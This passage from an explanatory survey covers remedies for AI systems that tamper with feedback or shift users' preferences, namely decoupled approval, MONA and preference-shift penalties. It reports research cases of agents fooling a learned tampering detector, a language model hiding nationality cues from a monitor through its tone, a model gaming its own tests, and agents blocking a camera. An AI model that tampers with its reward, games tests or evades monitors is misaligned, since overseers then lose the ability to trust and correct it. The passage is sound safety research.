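Here ∇log π(k) is the direction in which training moves the policy to make k more likely. Its average over the policy's own choices is zero, and c is independent of k, so c has no effect on the average update.

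The proof assumes that influence raises all ratings by the same amount. A good mood might do that, but persuasion usually doesn't. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist raises his rating of conspiracy theories in particular, so if asked about showing him another one, he would rate it too highly. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method could still work if the policy rarely chose such actions. The method also requires people to rate actions they haven't seen carried out.

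The experiments took place in a 3D world described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). An agent collects apples, and its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks that it can push or throw. Moving one block falsifies the next piece of feedback, while moving the other falsifies all later feedback. The blocks stand in for a person whose judgement the agent can affect. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets users hooked on games because their preferences then become easier to predict and satisfy.

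| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is the rate at which an agent disturbs them without any incentive. Decoupled approval matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary RL came from switching to approval and training the agent to consider only one step at a time, before the researchers added decoupling. The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, so the study did not test the quality of human feedback.

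The tampering detector was a learned model. It had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent, but the agent that trained against it learned to exploit it by nudging the two blocks alternately, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### One step at a time, with foresight

Training that considers only one step ahead normally produces short-sighted behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, restore the foresight by having the overseer supply it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL trains an action on the immediate reward plus the rewards that actually follow. MONA trains it on

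immediate reward + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later

The policy can still learn long plans if the overseer approves each step in advance. It gets no credit for a later reward that the overseer did not expect. In Bob's case, an overseer who foresees his conversion can mark down the first conspiracy theory, and the higher ratings Bob gives afterwards don't count in its favour. The forecast has to come before Bob changes, because the converted Bob would approve of the theory.

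The researchers tried MONA in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made a poor program look good. The model trained with MONA received less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on independent tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The data was deliberately biased so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while cash flow, the legitimate clue, agreed with it only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions did not depend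 on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality, but this may not be why the model hid its signals, because it still hid them when the team accidentally rewarded such mentions.

The third setting was a grid in which an agent could block a camera and score twice for a task it should have done once. An agent trained one step at a time did not learn to do this, while agents trained over longer horizons did.

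No person changed in any of these tests. The case for using MONA to protect people rests on a proof that the policy has no incentive to control later states or rewards. According to the same proof, the policy still has an incentive to control its present reward and approval, for example by convincing the rater that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy or any other trick that works within a single step. If a developer treats a whole conversation as one step, the policy can gain from anything it does to the user in that conversation.

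Basing approval on real outcomes also brings the problem back. When the researchers rated each rewritten application by the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, the policy learned to signal nationality to the copy. This conflicts with using outcomes to stop models from misleading people. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, ratings given after the simulated outcome led to a better chatbot because customers had discovered what they had actually bought. Rating in hindsight helps people judge, but it also rewards a policy for whatever it did to produce a favourable outcome. For very capable systems, Farquhar and colleagues prefer ratings based on foresight, along with other methods to stop single-step tricks.

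MONA also prevents a policy from learning good plans that its overseer can't recognise. A famous example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers accepted this drawback for future systems, but did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when undetected harmful plans were a smaller risk.

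### Penalising shifts in preferences

A recommender has no obvious way to ask viewers to approve each step in advance. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, instead penalise it for moving people away from "safe shifts", meaning changes that designers trust not to be harmful. They use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other, called natural preferences, is what the user would have come to prefer after seeing random recommendations. The penalised recommender maximises

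value to the current user + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences

All three terms measure the value of the items the user chose. If the recommender gives someone a taste that neither baseline contains, the first term rises but the other two fall.

The researchers tested this on simulated users who tended to adopt preferences that the feed could satisfy easily. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The table compares two recommenders that planned ahead and trained directly on these users.

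| Measure | Trained on engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the current user (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, but users received items that were also valuable under their initial and natural preferences. The penalised recommender's higher total is partly built in, because it was trained on that total. Whether a higher total makes people better off depends on whether these two baselines deserve the weight they are given. Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarising users showed that a random feed is not neutral, and a viewer who learns to enjoy serious documentaries has moved away from both baselines.

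A real platform can't look up what its users prefer or would have preferred, so it would have to estimate both with a learned user model. The team trained such a model on logged choices and used it to train and score further recommenders. The model gave the recommender trained only on engagement a total of 7.17, more than twice the true total of 3.36. Its estimate of engagement was almost right, at 6.49 against a true 6.40. Most of the error came from natural preferences, where it estimated 1.48 and the true value was −1.83, so it missed much of the harm by the natural baseline.

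Training had not rewarded this recommender for its total, so it had no incentive to find that error. A recommender trained with the penalty does have that incentive. In this test, the model rated it at 15.15, slightly below the true 15.52, and ranked the two recommenders correctly. But stronger optimisation could find forms of influence that the model misses. The policy would then exploit the learned model to get around a penalty on manipulation. The remedies for model exploitation would apply too, including pessimism about recommendations unlike those in the log.

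### Whose judgement should count?

Every method for limiting influence requires choosing which version of a person should judge the result. In a 2024 analysis of changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose values an AI should serve at each step.

| Objective | Whose values count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
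| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or make people miserable pursuing them |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Can't improve on how the person would have developed, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no change in how they develop | May leave little to do except nothing |
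| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step | Still allows immediate influence such as clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to choose that set, and can still reward influence away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to hold | Often allows only inaction |

An AI that optimizes initial reward can still have reason to influence a person, even though it gains nothing by changing the values it is scored on. In the paper's example, Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he rates every step at −10. The AI changes Derek because his original aim can't be met without changing him. Everitt and colleagues' design, in which the agent plans as if its reward function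 were fixed, doesn't rule out this kind of influence either.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is the most cautious. Its policy must do at least as well as inaction when judged by every set of values the person might come to hold, and no other policy may do better by one set without doing worse by another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies, because his original self objects to every conspiracy theory. The same caution could block a therapist or teacher whose purpose is to change people. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without settling the question.

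The table below compares how these remedies and the repairs to the reward model affect each failure. Many entries are based on simulations or proofs rather than tests with people.

| Remedy | Model exploitation | Misleading the overseer | Changing the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL or gradient penalty | Reduces it | No targeted effect | No targeted effect |
| Several reward models, or adversarial training | Reduces errors that the models don't share | Leaves errors that people share | No effect |
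| Labels on imagined behaviour | Can catch exploits before they happen | Helps only if people recognise the problem | Stops the policy from influencing later labels, if labelling ends before deployment |
| Fresh labels on the policy's outputs | Corrects it over several rounds | Can reward it | Can reward it |
| AI judge that filters training data | Adds another model to exploit | Mixed results; can make it subtler | Mixed results |
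| Debate | Reduced it, if the AI judge stands in for people | Reduced it, if the AI judge is the overseer; mixed results with people | Not tested |
| Ratings after the outcome | No direct effect | Reduces it when outcomes reveal the truth | Can reward it |
| Current reward, ignoring later changes | No effect | No effect | Removes the incentive to alter later feedback, but not all influence |
| Direct learning of the intended reward | Depends on the assumed link between feedback and wishes | Depends on the same assumption | Removes the incentive if the assumption is right |
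| Reward the user would have given | Adds a prediction that can be wrong | No effect on mistakes the user would have made anyway | Removes the incentive if the prediction is right |
| Decoupled approval | No effect | Helps only if the proposed action reveals the trick | Removes the incentive if influence raises all ratings equally |
| MONA | Stops multi-step exploits only | Stops multi-step tricks only | Removes the incentive for slow influence, but not for immediate persuasion |
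| Penalty on preference shifts | Adds a user model to exploit | No effect | Reduces it, along with some welcome change |
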